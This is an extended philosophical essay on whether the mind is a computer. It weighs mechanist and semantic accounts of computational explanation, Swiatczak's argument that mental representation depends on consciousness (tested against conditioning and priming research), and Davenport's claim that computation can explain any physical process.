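The same distinction matters for deep neural networks, which have many layers of units and learn from large amounts of data. Researchers now use them to model perception and brain activity, but how far they have succeeded is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites a 2023 critique by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. A network that predicts how the brain will respond to a picture explains that response only if it reaches its prediction by steps that the brain also takes.

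There are reasons to doubt that deep networks take the same steps as the brain. Neurons send separate pulses, called spikes, while the units of the best-known deep networks pass on continuously varying numbers. The usual training method also requires connections that can switch from exciting the next unit to inhibiting it, which real connections between neurons cannot do. Some researchers have built networks that spike or learn in more realistic ways, but these networks could still take different steps from the brain. The most useful tests are those for which rival models predict different results, such as adding noise to one sense, damaging part of the system or measuring how long the system takes to respond.

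### What does the explaining?

Philosophers who accept the same models disagree about why those models explain anything. Piccinini argues in *The Computational Theory of Cognition* that computation is a real process with a function. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but only pumping is its function. Similarly, a mechanism computes if its function is to manipulate certain variables according to rules, and if those variables could exist in many different materials. On this account a storm doesn't compute, because it has no function, and neither does a ruler unless someone has put it to use. Whether the brain computes is then a factual question, which we can settle by finding out what its parts do.

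Miłkowski holds a similar view, and *Beyond Formal Structure* (Miłkowski 2011) explains why the physical details matter. He imagines a Turing machine of steel and rubber that reads T or F from a paper tape and replaces it with the other letter. Its head is so worn that it tears the paper. The tearing could be predicted from an engineer's description of the machine, but not from its table. Psychologists rely on the same sort of evidence when they study brain injuries and reaction times. For example, if the brain kept a separate record of how reliable sight and touch each were, an injury might destroy the record and leave both senses intact. People would then still combine the two senses, but with the wrong weights.

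So for a mechanist, Ernst and Banks's result is the beginning of an explanation. Piccinini, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks anyone who proposes a computation to try to show how neurons could carry it out, as far as current neuroscience allows. Fodor, who thought psychology could proceed without neuroscience, would have disagreed.

Frances Egan thinks that computational models explain perception and behaviour by specifying the mathematical function a mechanism computes. In one theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target to find how far and in which direction the hand must move. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, compares this to a sailor who plots a course to buried treasure by subtracting his ship's position from the treasure's, both measured from his home port. Once we know which function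 a mechanism computes, we can use everything mathematicians know about that function. The mechanism would compute the same function in any environment.

However, the same inner states can represent different things in different environments. Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states track the edges of objects, and an exact physical copy on a planet where light behaves differently, so that the same states track shadows. Both mechanisms compute the same function by the same steps, and both help their owners see. We would say that one represents edges and the other shadows, but Egan regards this as an "intentional gloss", an informal commentary that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain. The theory itself needs only the mathematics, the steps and some facts about the normal environment. For sight and touch, the important fact is that both signals normally vary with the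 height of the same object.

Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla think that Egan's view gets psychology backwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they point out that scientists who study perception identify its states by what they represent, for example as an estimate that something is 5 metres away. The number 5 depends on our choice of units, since in feet it would be about 16.4, so it is hard to believe that the number, rather than the distance, matters to the visual system. Egan could answer that changing the units preserves the relations between the numbers and leaves the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 unchanged.

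A stronger point in Burge's favour is that averaging two signals makes sense only when both are about the same thing. Averaging the height of a ridge with the loudness of a bell would be pointless. Egan can reply that her fact about the environment, that both signals vary with the height of the ridge, covers this. The disagreement is then over whether saying that both signals represent the height adds anything to that fact.

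One candidate is error, as when Ernst and Banks's observers perceived a ridge where there was none. For Egan, the mechanism in this situation computes its usual function in an environment where doing so does not help, and we call the result a mistake because we are interested in the ability to see. Burge would say that being accurate or inaccurate is part of what a perceptual state is.

*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) accepts Egan's standard for what counts as part of a theory and argues that some research meets it. Its example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition. According to Heemskerk, the scientists sorted neural states by what they represented, and based this on which differences between faces the brain itself could register and use rather than on what was easiest to explain to readers.

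Another objection, from Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, is that we sometimes need to know what a state represents before we can say which function the system computes. Suppose a device with two inputs outputs a high voltage if at least one input is high, and a low voltage if both are low. The device computes OR if a high voltage stands for "something is touching the sensor", but AND if a low voltage does. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that a full list of how the device responds to each voltage leaves nothing undetermined. She is right about the device's behaviour, but OR and AND are still different functions, and the list gives no reason to choose one over the other.

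In 2014, Egan held that representing numbers is essential to computational states. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), she goes further and sees little point in asking whether they really represent particular vectors, because describing them that way is also a convenience.

Both sides appeal to what scientists do, but this helps them less than they would like. Favela and Machery surveyed neuroscientists and psychologists in 2023. In their *Reply to Ben Baker* they report that these researchers consider representations important, do not really know what the word means, and are unwilling to describe brain activity as misrepresenting anything. This is awkward for Burge, who holds that a state can represent only if it can also misrepresent.

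Richmond would set all these questions aside, because a computational model that correctly describes the brain's causes and effects explains them whether or not the brain "really is" a computer. Hospital teams have improved how they transfer patients from surgery to intensive care by copying Formula 1 pit crews, and we can understand why this worked without a theory of racing cars. Scientists likewise borrowed from computing a vocabulary for breaking a complicated process into simple steps, comparing the resources that different methods need, and building complex operations out of simple ones. These tools suit the questions scientists ask about the brain.

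Richmond's account explains well why computational models succeed, even where people dispute the definition of a computer. But it also means that their success is not evidence for computationalism. Richmond says he is not arguing for that view, and someone who thinks the brain is not a computer can agree with everything he says. A computationalist who wants the models to count as evidence needs something like Piccinini's account of what it takes to compute.

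### A kind of computation of its own

Piccinini and Bahar (2013) argue in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* that the brain computes, but that its computations are neither digital nor analogue.

A digital computation, such as the parity checker's, operates on strings of digits, and only the digits and their order matter. Spikes look like digits, and McCulloch and Pitts treated them that way. But Piccinini (2021) argues in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* that how the brain works usually depends on how often a neuron fires or exactly when. Turning a series of spikes into a string of 1s and 0s would require dividing time into slots, and a slightly different division could give a different string. In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini adds that mainstream studies of the nervous system have found no such slots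 that matter to how it works.

An analogue computer, in the strict sense, operates on quantities that vary continuously, such as a voltage. Spikes are separate events, so they do not fit this description either.

Maley disagrees, mainly because he defines "analogue" differently. For him, a representation is analogue if one magnitude represents another, whether or not the first varies smoothly. In a mercury thermometer, the height of the column represents the temperature, whereas a digital thermometer shows 29 degrees as a 2 followed by a 9. Some old analogue computers had parts whose voltage jumped from one value to the next, but six volts still represented six. A neuron that fires faster the more the elbow bends is analogue in the same sense. Piccinini says he accepts Maley's main conclusion, given this definition.

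The rules of classical computationalism cannot be the rules that neurons follow directly. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that theories built on non-neural notions of computation must be replaced or reinterpreted in terms of what neurons do. Piccinini argues that the same thinking could still occur in other materials, because the rules neurons follow depend on the frequency and timing of signals, and things other than neurons can produce such signals. He gives a similar reply to the objection that brains use chemical signals and computers do not. Engineers have built mechanical computers and are developing DNA computers, so chemical signals can be part of a computation too.

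### Three meanings of "information"

Psychologists often skip these debates and say that the mind processes information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "little more than an empty slogan" unless they explain what they mean by "information", and it distinguishes three senses of the word.

In Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory, information is a reduction in uncertainty. Learning the result of a fair coin toss halves the number of possibilities, which counts as one bit. *Information Theory and Cognition* points out that the theory concerns the whole range of messages someone might have sent, while a psychologist usually wants to know about a particular one. A tape recorder that plays back a radio message handles plenty of information in Shannon's sense, but it hardly seems to compute.

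Natural information is a reliable correlation. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, and spots carry information about chickenpox. The test case here is a thermostat with a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it switches on the heating. Its shape carries information about the temperature, and the thermostat uses that information, but most people would not say that it computes. One can insist that it does, in a trivial way. Then "the mind processes information" is true, but it's also true of a thermostat, and the interesting question is what else the mind does. (The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, raises a similar problem.)

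Semantic information is what a state represents, and it can be false. The signals in the sight-and-touch experiment carried information in all three senses if they represented a height. It is less clear whether the strip in the thermostat carries semantic information. If the strip is beside a fire, it will switch off the heating while the rest of the room is cold. It may have misrepresented the room's temperature or only responded to its own, and nothing about the strip seems to determine which.

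If Fodor is right that computation requires representation, computationalists must explain how brain states come to be about anything in order to explain how the brain computes. Chalmers and Piccinini disagree with him, so they can treat the meaning of thoughts as a separate problem, but a theory of the mind still has to solve it.

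## Swiatczak's objection that mental representation depends on consciousness

In his 2011 paper in *Minds and Machines*, the one that Davenport answered, Bartlomiej Swiatczak argues against computationalism roughly as follows:

1. Computationalists say that thinking is the manipulation of structured representations according to their form. Many materials can carry the same forms, so many materials could carry the same thoughts, and consciousness matters little.
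2. Neuroscientists have found that mental representations necessarily involve consciousness. It makes people aware of their thoughts, and it also constantly changes what those thoughts cause.
3. Consciousness has a biochemical basis in the brain, so mental representations are biochemical too.
4. Therefore thoughts could not exist in just any material, and computationalism is wrong.

Step 1 describes classical computationalism, but a connectionist network can also run on different materials, so the conclusion would count against connectionism too. Step 2 needs experimental support, and Swiatczak looks for much of it in research on conditioning, the kind of learning that led Pavlov's dogs to salivate at a signal that food was coming.

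### Learning to blink at a tone

People blink when a puff of air hits the eye. If a tone repeatedly comes shortly before the puff, they start to blink at the tone. In delay training, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, and the two end together. In trace training, a short silence separates the tone from the puff, so the learner has to connect the puff with a sound that has already stopped.

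Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical-Conditioning and Brain Systems*, compared the two procedures, using a silence of half a second to one second in trace training. They played two sounds, only one of which came before a puff, and measured learning by how much more often a person blinked at that sound than at the other. Some participants had amnesia because of damage to the hippocampus and nearby structures, which people need to form conscious memories of facts and events. After training, Clark and Squire assessed how aware the participants had become of the timing of the sounds and puffs. The group sizes below come from Clark's *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*.

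| Participants | Delay training | Trace training |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who noticed the pattern | 7, learned | 7, learned |
| Volunteers who did not notice it | 3, learned | 7, did not learn |
| Patients with amnesia | 4, learned | 4, did not learn |

Clark and Squire concluded that awareness is necessary for trace learning but unrelated to delay learning. They proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, can support delay learning without conscious memory. They proposed that trace learning also needs the hippocampus, because the learner must form conscious knowledge of the pattern. The groups were small, and the evidence that healthy people can learn from delay training without noticing the pattern came from only three volunteers.

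The trace result is a correlation with several possible explanations. Noticing the pattern might cause the learning. Learning might come first, so that people notice the pattern because they find themselves blinking at one of the sounds. Or people who pay more attention might do better at both. In 2000 Joseph Manns, Clark and Squire tracked noticing and learning during trace training by asking 14 people to predict the puff and 12 others to predict their own blinks. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, reports that only those who predicted the puff learned. In that group, correct predictions and well-timed blinks became more common at about the same time, which is compatible with all three explanations.

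Clark and Squire had already tried to change people's awareness instead of just measuring it. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), they gave some participants a demanding task during training to make them less likely to notice the pattern. This disrupted trace learning but not delay learning. The experiment is better evidence than measurement alone that trace learning depends on awareness, but a demanding task also takes up attention, which trace learning may need regardless of awareness.

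Even if we accept all these results, they only partly support Swiatczak's objection. After delay training, people who had not noticed that one sound came before the puff still blinked at that sound. Their brains must have registered the connection in some way. If that counts as a representation, his own evidence includes a representation that does not depend on awareness of what it represents.

### The sea slug

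Swiatczak also cites Eric Kandel's research on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, the spout through which it expels water. Experimenters touched the siphon lightly and then gave the tail an electric shock. After several pairings, a light touch alone made the slug pull in its gill much harder.

Kandel and his colleagues traced this change to particular cells. The shock activates neurons that release serotonin onto the endings of the sensory neurons from the siphon. The serotonin sets off chemical reactions that make those endings release more of their own transmitter at each touch. The effect is greatest if the sensory neuron has just fired, because firing lets in calcium, which boosts the reactions. This is how the slug's nervous system responds to the order of events, a touch and then a shock. With enough training, the neurons also switch on genes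 and grow new connections.

Swiatczak holds that mental representations are biochemical, and scientists know the biochemistry of a learned association in the slug. But that chemistry serves to strengthen a connection when two signals arrive in the right order. Connectionists use rules of this kind, which do not depend on serotonin, to change the weights in a network.

The sea slug example also raises a problem for step 2. If the slug's strengthened connection is a mental representation, then either sea slugs are conscious or some mental representations do not require consciousness. If it is not, then Kandel's findings show that learning in slugs is biochemical, which nobody disputes, but do not settle what thoughts are.

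### Whether delay learning needs awareness too

Since 2011, the evidence from eyeblink conditioning has moved in Swiatczak's favour. In *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011), Peter Lovibond and colleagues ran two experiments with Clark and Squire's procedure. Only the people who had noticed the pattern learned, in both delay and trace training. Knuttinen (2001) had also found that awareness was associated with both kinds of learning. In *Parallel acquisition of awareness and differential delay eyeblink conditioning* (2012), Gabrielle Weidemann and a colleague found that awareness and delay learning developed roughly in parallel, as Manns had found for trace learning.

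Squire's group replied that two sounds might involve the hippocampus even in delay training, and that a single sound would be a purer test. They had results to support this. In groups of 20, people's early awareness of the pattern correlated with their blinking at 0.49 in trace training and −0.13 in delay training.

Weidemann, Lovibond and others then ran the single-sound test on 166 students, in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (2013). Almost everyone notices the pattern when there is only one sound, so the experimenters disguised it. They told the students that the experiment was about hearing, asked them to match the volume of the tone to one of several spoken letters, and mixed in puffs without a tone. Students who noticed the pattern anyway learned more than those who did not, and this was equally true of delay and trace training. For 79 students,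 the experimenters could estimate when each began to expect the puff, and blinking at the tone increased after that point. The students classed as unaware showed a slight sign of learning, but it disappeared under a stricter test of unawareness, which suggests that a few of them had noticed something.

These studies still left open whether awareness caused the learning. Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, varied awareness without changing the task. They showed 80 students a series of coloured shapes, each followed by a tone or a puff. The students had to press one button when a shape was the same as the last one and another when they heard a tone. They had to attend to everything but did not need to connect the shapes with the puffs. For 60 of them, one shape always came before the puff. The experimenters told 20 of these students which shape it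 was, told another 20 only that the two tasks were related, and told the remaining 20 nothing.

| What the students knew at the start | How many were aware of the pattern afterwards |
|---|---|
| Which shape came before the puff | 20 of 20 |
| That the tasks were related | 16 of 20 |
| Nothing | 9 of 20 |

Students who knew the right shape blinked at it more than at the others from the first block of trials. Those who knew nothing did no better than the final 20 students, for whom the puffs were unrelated to the shapes. In the two less informed groups together, 15 students never worked out the pattern, and they showed no learning after 240 trials. The 25 who worked it out eventually blinked as selectively as the students who knew the answer from the start.

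This is the best evidence that awareness causes delay learning, at least in conditions like these. But some of the blinks may have been deliberate. Each shape appeared more than a second before the puff, which is enough time to decide to close your eyes. Anders Rasmussen and Dan-Anders Jirenhed's *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) showed that people can voluntarily produce blinks that look like conditioned ones. Weidemann and colleagues discarded blinks that were suspiciously early, long and large, but they acknowledge that other researchers have questioned this method. If the remaining blinks were deliberate, the experiment would show that to dodge a puff, people need to know when it is coming, and an unconscious process in the cerebellum could still exist.

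Clark, Manns and Squire reported evidence for such a process in 2001. In their trials, a tone came sometimes with a puff of air and sometimes alone, in runs of up to four. People tended to commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a puff after a run of tones alone and a tone alone after a run of puffs. In trace training, they blinked more when they expected a puff. In delay training, they blinked most after a run of puffs, when they least expected another, so their blinking followed recent experience and not conscious expectation. Weidemann and Lovibond doubt that this shows learning, since a recent puff might simply make people more inclined to blink.

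More recent work has not ended the dispute. In *Fast implicit and slow explicit learning of temporal context* (2025), participants learned that a light or dark tunnel on a screen signalled how long they had to wait. The experimenters recorded deliberate button presses and anticipatory blinks. The blinks were almost always more precise than the button presses, and in most participants the timing of the two was not systematically related.

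Research on fear shows a similar pattern. In these experiments, one picture comes before a mild electric shock and another does not. In 2020, Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed 41 studies in which experimenters had tried to hide this connection, and found no convincing evidence that people learned to fear the picture without awareness. Better-designed studies were less likely to conclude that such learning had occurred, and the distribution of results suggested that some failures to find it had gone unpublished.

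The result may depend on how learning is measured, however. Dieuwke Sevenster and colleagues reported in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* (2014) that people sweated more at the threatening picture only if they could consciously tell it from the safe one, but their startle reflex did not depend on this. Lauren Hopkins and colleagues found in *Eye Movements Index Implicit Memory Expression in Fear Conditioning* (2015) that people's eye movements distinguished the object that predicted a shock before they could say which it was, though only 11 people contributed to that comparison.

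There is less good evidence than there was in 1998 that people learn such patterns without noticing them, which gives Swiatczak's objection some support. But Weidemann and colleagues, whose work contributes to that support, conclude that human conditioning is a "controlled cognitive process", which fits Fodor's view. A single sentence, such as "the blue star always comes before the airpuff", was enough to change when people blinked. A system that can use a sentence to time a blink is a natural candidate for one that processes structured symbols.

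### Sleepers, insects and unresponsive patients

If trace learning requires awareness, then finding it should be a way to detect awareness. Anat Arzi and colleagues showed in 2012 that sleeping people could learn that a tone predicted a smell after a gap, and sniff accordingly. Gottlieb cites research in which trace learning in insects depends on attention, as it seems to in people. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues reported in 2009 that some patients in vegetative or minimally conscious states could learn to expect a puff of air, whereas healthy people under anaesthetic could not.

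Bekinschtein and colleagues inferred that the patients might be partly conscious, but their results fit equally well with the view that trace learning does not require consciousness. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *The learning-consciousness connection*, think the evidence mostly supports a link between trace learning and conscious experience, though they call that evidence "inconclusive". Gottlieb is more sceptical. He reviews the main theories of consciousness and argues that trace learning is clear evidence of consciousness on only a handful of them.

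### Representation without awareness

Step 2 is about all mental representations, but conditioning is only one kind of learning. People also use representations when they read a sentence, plan a route or recognise a friend, and there is separate evidence that some of these representations can function unconsciously.

People with blindsight have damage to the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, and they say they see nothing in part of their visual field. According to Block's (1995) *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, a patient shown a vertical line there reports seeing nothing, but guesses correctly when the experimenter insists that he choose between vertical and horizontal. Some patients can also shape their hand correctly to grasp an object they say they cannot see. Similarly, some people who have lost the ability to recognise faces are very good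 at guessing which of two names belongs to a face they find unfamiliar.

Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is poor conscious vision, and that patients have faint experiences they are too cautious to report. This is a serious objection, since a patient who says "I saw nothing" may mean "nothing worth mentioning", and this possibility is hard to rule out for any patient.

Experiments on healthy people avoid some of the difficulties with evidence from brain damage. In masked priming, experimenters show a word or number too briefly for people to see it, with other shapes just before and after to hide it. In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people a number for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, then asked whether a second, visible number was larger or smaller than 5. People answered faster if the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. Eva Van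 den Bussche and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in 2009 and concluded that people can process the meaning of hidden words and numbers.

More ambitious claims about unconscious processing have replicated less well. Liad Mudrik and colleagues reported in 2011 that people can tell unconsciously whether an object fits the scene around it, because hidden pictures entered awareness sooner when they contained an out-of-place object. Pieter Moors and colleagues could not reproduce this result in 2016. In 2018 Mudrik and Natalie Biderman failed to reproduce a related effect that Mudrik had reported earlier. Unconscious processing therefore seems likely to handle single words and numbers better than the relations between things.

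Memory provides a different kind of example. Squire and colleagues trained two patients with severe amnesia to pick the correct object from each of several pairs. The training took many weeks, because the patients could not remember earlier sessions. By the end, one chose correctly 95% of the time and the other 100%, according to a press release from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), but neither could explain how. One said that "somehow or another the hand goes for it". Their knowledge was rigid, and their performance collapsed when the experimenters changed the format of the task.

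The patients saw the objects and were unaware only of what they had learned about them. A defender of Swiatczak could therefore say that their knowledge still depended on consciousness in a general sense. But the claim that learners have to be awake and perceiving is much weaker than step 2, which requires each representation to be conscious.

Even Phillips's position allows for unconscious processing in the brain. Gottlieb notes that people who deny unconscious seeing still accept that the visual system detects edges without our awareness. The observers in the sight-and-touch experiment also combined conflicting heights without noticing.

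Swiatczak could reply that such states are not *mental* representations, because only conscious states qualify. That would make step 2 true by definition, but it would weaken the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in the computational theory of mind a representation is an "information-bearing structure", which need not be conscious. Computationalists could agree not to call these structures "mental" and still use them to explain thinking.

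### From making a difference to not being computation

Suppose step 2 is right after all, and no one can think without consciousness. Whether this refutes computationalism depends on what "consciousness" means, and Block distinguishes two kinds. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for rationally controlling speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself.

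The conditioning experiments tested access, since participants were classed as "aware" if they could answer questions about the pattern or press a button at the right time. Unaware participants still heard the tones and felt the puffs, so there is no reason to think that they lacked experience of either. They lacked knowledge of the relation between the tones and the puffs in a form that they could report and use.

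Access consciousness poses no obvious problem for computationalism, because it consists in information reaching the systems that use it. In one such model, by Birch and colleagues, a central unit exchanges signals with separate units for sensing, moving, remembering and evaluating, so that each can use what the others have registered. They agree with Swiatczak that some learning probably requires conscious experience, but they propose that any animal with this arrangement would be conscious. Computationalists would try to describe the arrangement as a computation.

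Consciousness can change what thoughts cause even if thought is computation. Swiatczak presents this change as a problem for a theory on which the form of a symbol determines its effects. But even in a Turing machine, those effects also depend on the machine's state. The parity checker's response to a 1, for example, depends on which state it is in. If becoming conscious of a thought puts the brain into a different state, the same thought can have different effects afterwards, and a table of rules can include this.

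Phenomenal consciousness is a harder case, and Swiatczak's argument could have some force here. If experience itself, and not just the availability of information, changes what thoughts cause, a computational account might leave something out. But the experiments do not show that it does. Block warns against a similar inference, from blindsight to the conclusion that experience makes reasoning possible. Blindsight patients do not reason with information they cannot consciously see, but they lack access to it as well as experience of it, and the lack of access is enough to explain this. Gottlieb makes a related point about learning, that a conscious state can cause a behaviour through its other properties rather than because it is conscious.

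Block takes seriously the idea that experience contributes to thinking, and compares it to the water in a hydraulic computer. Such a computer calculates by moving water through pipes and valves, and would stop if drained, but an electrical computer could carry out the same computation without water. If experience is like the water, human thinking depends on it, but the same thinking could occur in something without experience.

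Swiatczak therefore has to show that nothing else could do what experience does in us. Block himself thinks that we know too little about phenomenal consciousness to say whether a substitute could do the same job. Biological naturalists believe that consciousness depends on the specific powers of living brains, but the finding that people have to notice a pattern before they can learn it does not support this further claim. Some connectionists even accept something close to step 2. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie argued in 1999 that phenomenal experience is identical with the brain's explicit representation of information in stable patterns of activity across networks of neurons. On their view, every explicit representation is conscious, but thinking is still computation.

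Step 3 does not fill the gap either. Human thoughts may well be biochemical, just as the parity checker is brass when built out of brass. Davenport goes further, replying that if consciousness is a physical process, as Swiatczak accepts, then computation can explain it.

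## Davenport's reply that any physical process can be explained as computation

Davenport's reply to Swiatczak does not depend on how the experiments on learning and awareness turn out. Even if nobody can think without consciousness, he argues, computationalism survives:

1. Computation, "properly understood", can describe and explain any physical process.
2. Swiatczak accepts that consciousness has a physical basis.
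3. So computation can describe and explain consciousness, along with anything that depends on it.
4. So Swiatczak's argument against computationalism fails.

The third line is implicit in Davenport's own summary. He concedes that "we may not have much idea" how a physical system might implement consciousness, and he describes consciousness as an unclear collection of notions. He then hypothesizes that all of our mental life, including consciousness, results from computational processes and so is not tied to biochemistry.

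Only the hypothesis contradicts Swiatczak's conclusion that thoughts could not exist in just any material. Someone could agree that computation can describe everything a brain does and still believe that only living cells can think. The reply may be good enough as a defence, since Swiatczak was the one claiming a refutation, but it gives no reason to think that a mind could run on anything except a brain.

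### The argument from prediction

Davenport had already made a positive case in *Computationalism: The Very Idea* (2000), which goes roughly like this:

1. Thinking agents have the best chance of success if they can predict what will happen around them.
2. Models make prediction possible, so these agents presumably contain a model of their environment.
3. To construct a model, something has to build a physical device with the right dynamics, meaning one whose states change over time in the right way.
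4. A program, together with the computation it defines, is an abstract specification of a causal system.
5. So we can describe an agent's model in computational terms, and presumably the rest of the agent too.

He concludes that computationalism must be correct.

A simple example of an agent is a controller that has to keep an empty mountain hut above 15 °C. The boiler takes an hour to produce any heat. If the controller waited until the hut cooled to 15 °C on a freezing night, the temperature would fall to about 13.6 °C before the boiler helped, so the controller has to act on a prediction.

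Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the unheated hut keeps 90.5% of its warmth each hour. A capacitor, which stores electric charge, loses its voltage through a resistor according to the same law. An engineer can choose the parts so that one second in the circuit corresponds to one hour in the hut, and let 0.1 volts stand for one degree. If the hut is at 20 °C now, the controller charges the capacitor to 2 volts. The voltage reaches 1.5 after 2.9 seconds, so the hut will reach 15 °C in 2.9 hours and the boiler should start in 1.9 hours. A program could make the same prediction by starting at 20 and repeatedly multiplying by 0.905.

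| Steps | Hut, one hour per step | Circuit, one second per step | Program, one multiplication per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 °C | 2.00 V | 20.0 |
| 1 | 18.1 °C | 1.81 V | 18.1 |
| 2 | 16.4 °C | 1.64 V | 16.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 °C | 1.48 V | 14.8 |

Davenport's second premise needs the word "presumably" because a controller can sometimes work without a model. It could start the boiler whenever the hut cooled to 16.6 °C. That would work while it was 0 °C outside, but at −10 °C the boiler would start too late. Research would have to show how far real animals get by on simple rules like this.

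The conclusion follows from the fourth premise, which applies to far more than agents. The program in the last column describes the hut and the circuit equally well, although the hut predicts nothing and contains no model. If a program can specify any causal system, we don't need the first three premises to conclude that we can describe an agent in computational terms.

Davenport also says that computation, properly understood, "would seem to be the only possible form of explanation". If every explanation is computational, then to say that thinking has a computational explanation is only to say that it has an explanation.

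### The simulated stomach

Forecasting a storm accurately doesn't show that the storm computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the same point about rivers, ecosystems and planetary systems. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, adds that scientists don't explain galaxies as performing computations, whereas neuroscientists and psychologists do explain nervous systems and minds that way.

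A program can simulate a stomach by tracking the acid, the enzymes and the remaining protein, but it doesn't digest any food. Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, argues more generally that if a thing's computational properties determined what it physically was, a simulation of the thing would be that thing.

Some simulations do produce the real thing, though. A laptop that simulates the painted wheel from earlier really checks parity, and a simulated adding machine really adds. The wheel's job is to give an answer, which a voltage can carry as well as a wheel can, but a voltage can't break down food as a stomach does.

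So a computational description of thinking doesn't settle whether thinking is more like checking parity or more like digestion. Playing chess seems more like checking parity, since a computer's checkmate is a real checkmate. The answer is much less clear for conscious experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how fine-grained a description must be to capture what experience depends on.

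This leaves Davenport with a dilemma. The wide claim, that computation can describe the mind, is fairly safe, but computation can describe a stomach equally well. Swiatczak denies the narrow claim, that a mind could exist in a different material, and the wide claim doesn't imply it.

One response is to accept that stomachs compute. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls limited pancomputationalism, every physical system performs some computation, and brains and stomachs differ because they compute different things. This makes computational explanations informative again, as long as an object doesn't perform every computation at once. Davenport's 2000 paper argues against those who think it does. But accepting that stomachs compute doesn't help with the narrow claim, because thinking could be a computation and still need neurons, just as digestion would be a computation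 that still needs acid.

The premises about prediction support a narrower claim better than they support the wide one. The hut's controller works equally well with a capacitor or a program, because a model only has to have the right dynamics and run fast enough to be useful. If brains think partly by running models, that part of thinking could happen in other materials. This argument is a reconstruction, and its conclusion is narrower than Davenport's hypothesis. It covers planning a route or deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it may not cover having a headache, which is not obviously a way of predicting anything. It also depends on evidence that brains do run models.

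### The physical Church–Turing thesis

Even the wide claim is less certain than it looks if "computation" means what Turing machines do, because it then requires Turing machines to be able to describe every physical process. This is the bold physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. The original thesis concerns only pencil-and-paper methods, and the evidence for it is mostly mathematical and has no bearing on atoms or weather.

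Piccinini rejected the bold version because of random processes, and radioactive decay illustrates the problem. Suppose a detector sits next to a radioactive sample that never runs out, and writes 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, the string of digits is truly random.

The detector will almost certainly write an endless string that no Turing machine could print. Each Turing machine has a finite table, so in principle we could list all the tables, starting with the shortest, and so list every endless string that a Turing machine can print. No such list contains all the endless strings, because we can always construct a missing one by making its first digit different from the first digit of the first string, its second digit different from the second digit of the second string, and so on. The chance that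 the detector will match any particular string forever is zero, and adding up these zeros for the whole list still gives zero.

There are two ways to respond. One is to retreat to the modest physical thesis, which covers only processes that people could use to compute something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the user of such a process must be able to choose the input, read the output without error and repeat the procedure to check the answer. Someone must also be able to state the rule connecting inputs to outputs without first running the process. The detector fails this test because nobody can choose its input. Every computer ever built fits the modest thesis, but the thesis doesn't imply that every physical process is a computation, so it can't support Davenport's first premise.

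The other response is to ask only for an approximate description. A computer with its own source of randomness can't reproduce the detector's string, but it can produce strings with the same statistics, which for most purposes describes radioactive decay well. Likewise, if the hut really kept 90.48% of its warmth each hour instead of 90.5%, the program's prediction would be wrong by less than half a minute. How good an approximation we can get depends on how much we know about the system and how much computing power we have.

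Davenport's first premise is probably best understood as a claim about simulation, since he says that computation can describe and explain physical processes, not that it can duplicate them. But the encyclopedia distinguishes simulation in which a computer represents roughly how something behaves from simulation in which one computer computes the same function as another. Only the second kind implies that the simulated thing computes. The premise is plausible if it refers to the first kind, but then it is also true of the stomach.

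Davenport could also widen the meaning of "computation" to include random and continuous processes. That would make the premise very hard to deny, but mainly because "computation" would then mean little more than "process that follows physical laws".

### Medium-independence

To defend the narrow claim, a computationalist needs a property that brains share with calculators but not with stomachs. Piccinini proposes medium-independence, which requires that the variables a mechanism manipulates could exist in many materials. The mechanism's rule must respond only to certain differences in what it processes and ignore all other physical properties. A calculator meets this requirement because its circuits respond to differences in voltage, whatever the colour of the wires, but a stomach does not.

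Medium-independence requires more than multiple realisability. Corkscrews are multiply realisable because they can differ in material and design, but they all have to act on corks. For medium-independence, the corks would have to be replaceable too.

Piccinini and Bahar, in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, said that brains pass the test because spikes look similar whether they come from sight, hearing or touch, and because a silicon circuit could also produce them. Maley thinks neither reason shows this. The first is about what causes the spikes, but the question is which properties of the spikes matter to the neurons that receive them. The second shows only that spikes are multiply realisable, which is also true of corkscrews.

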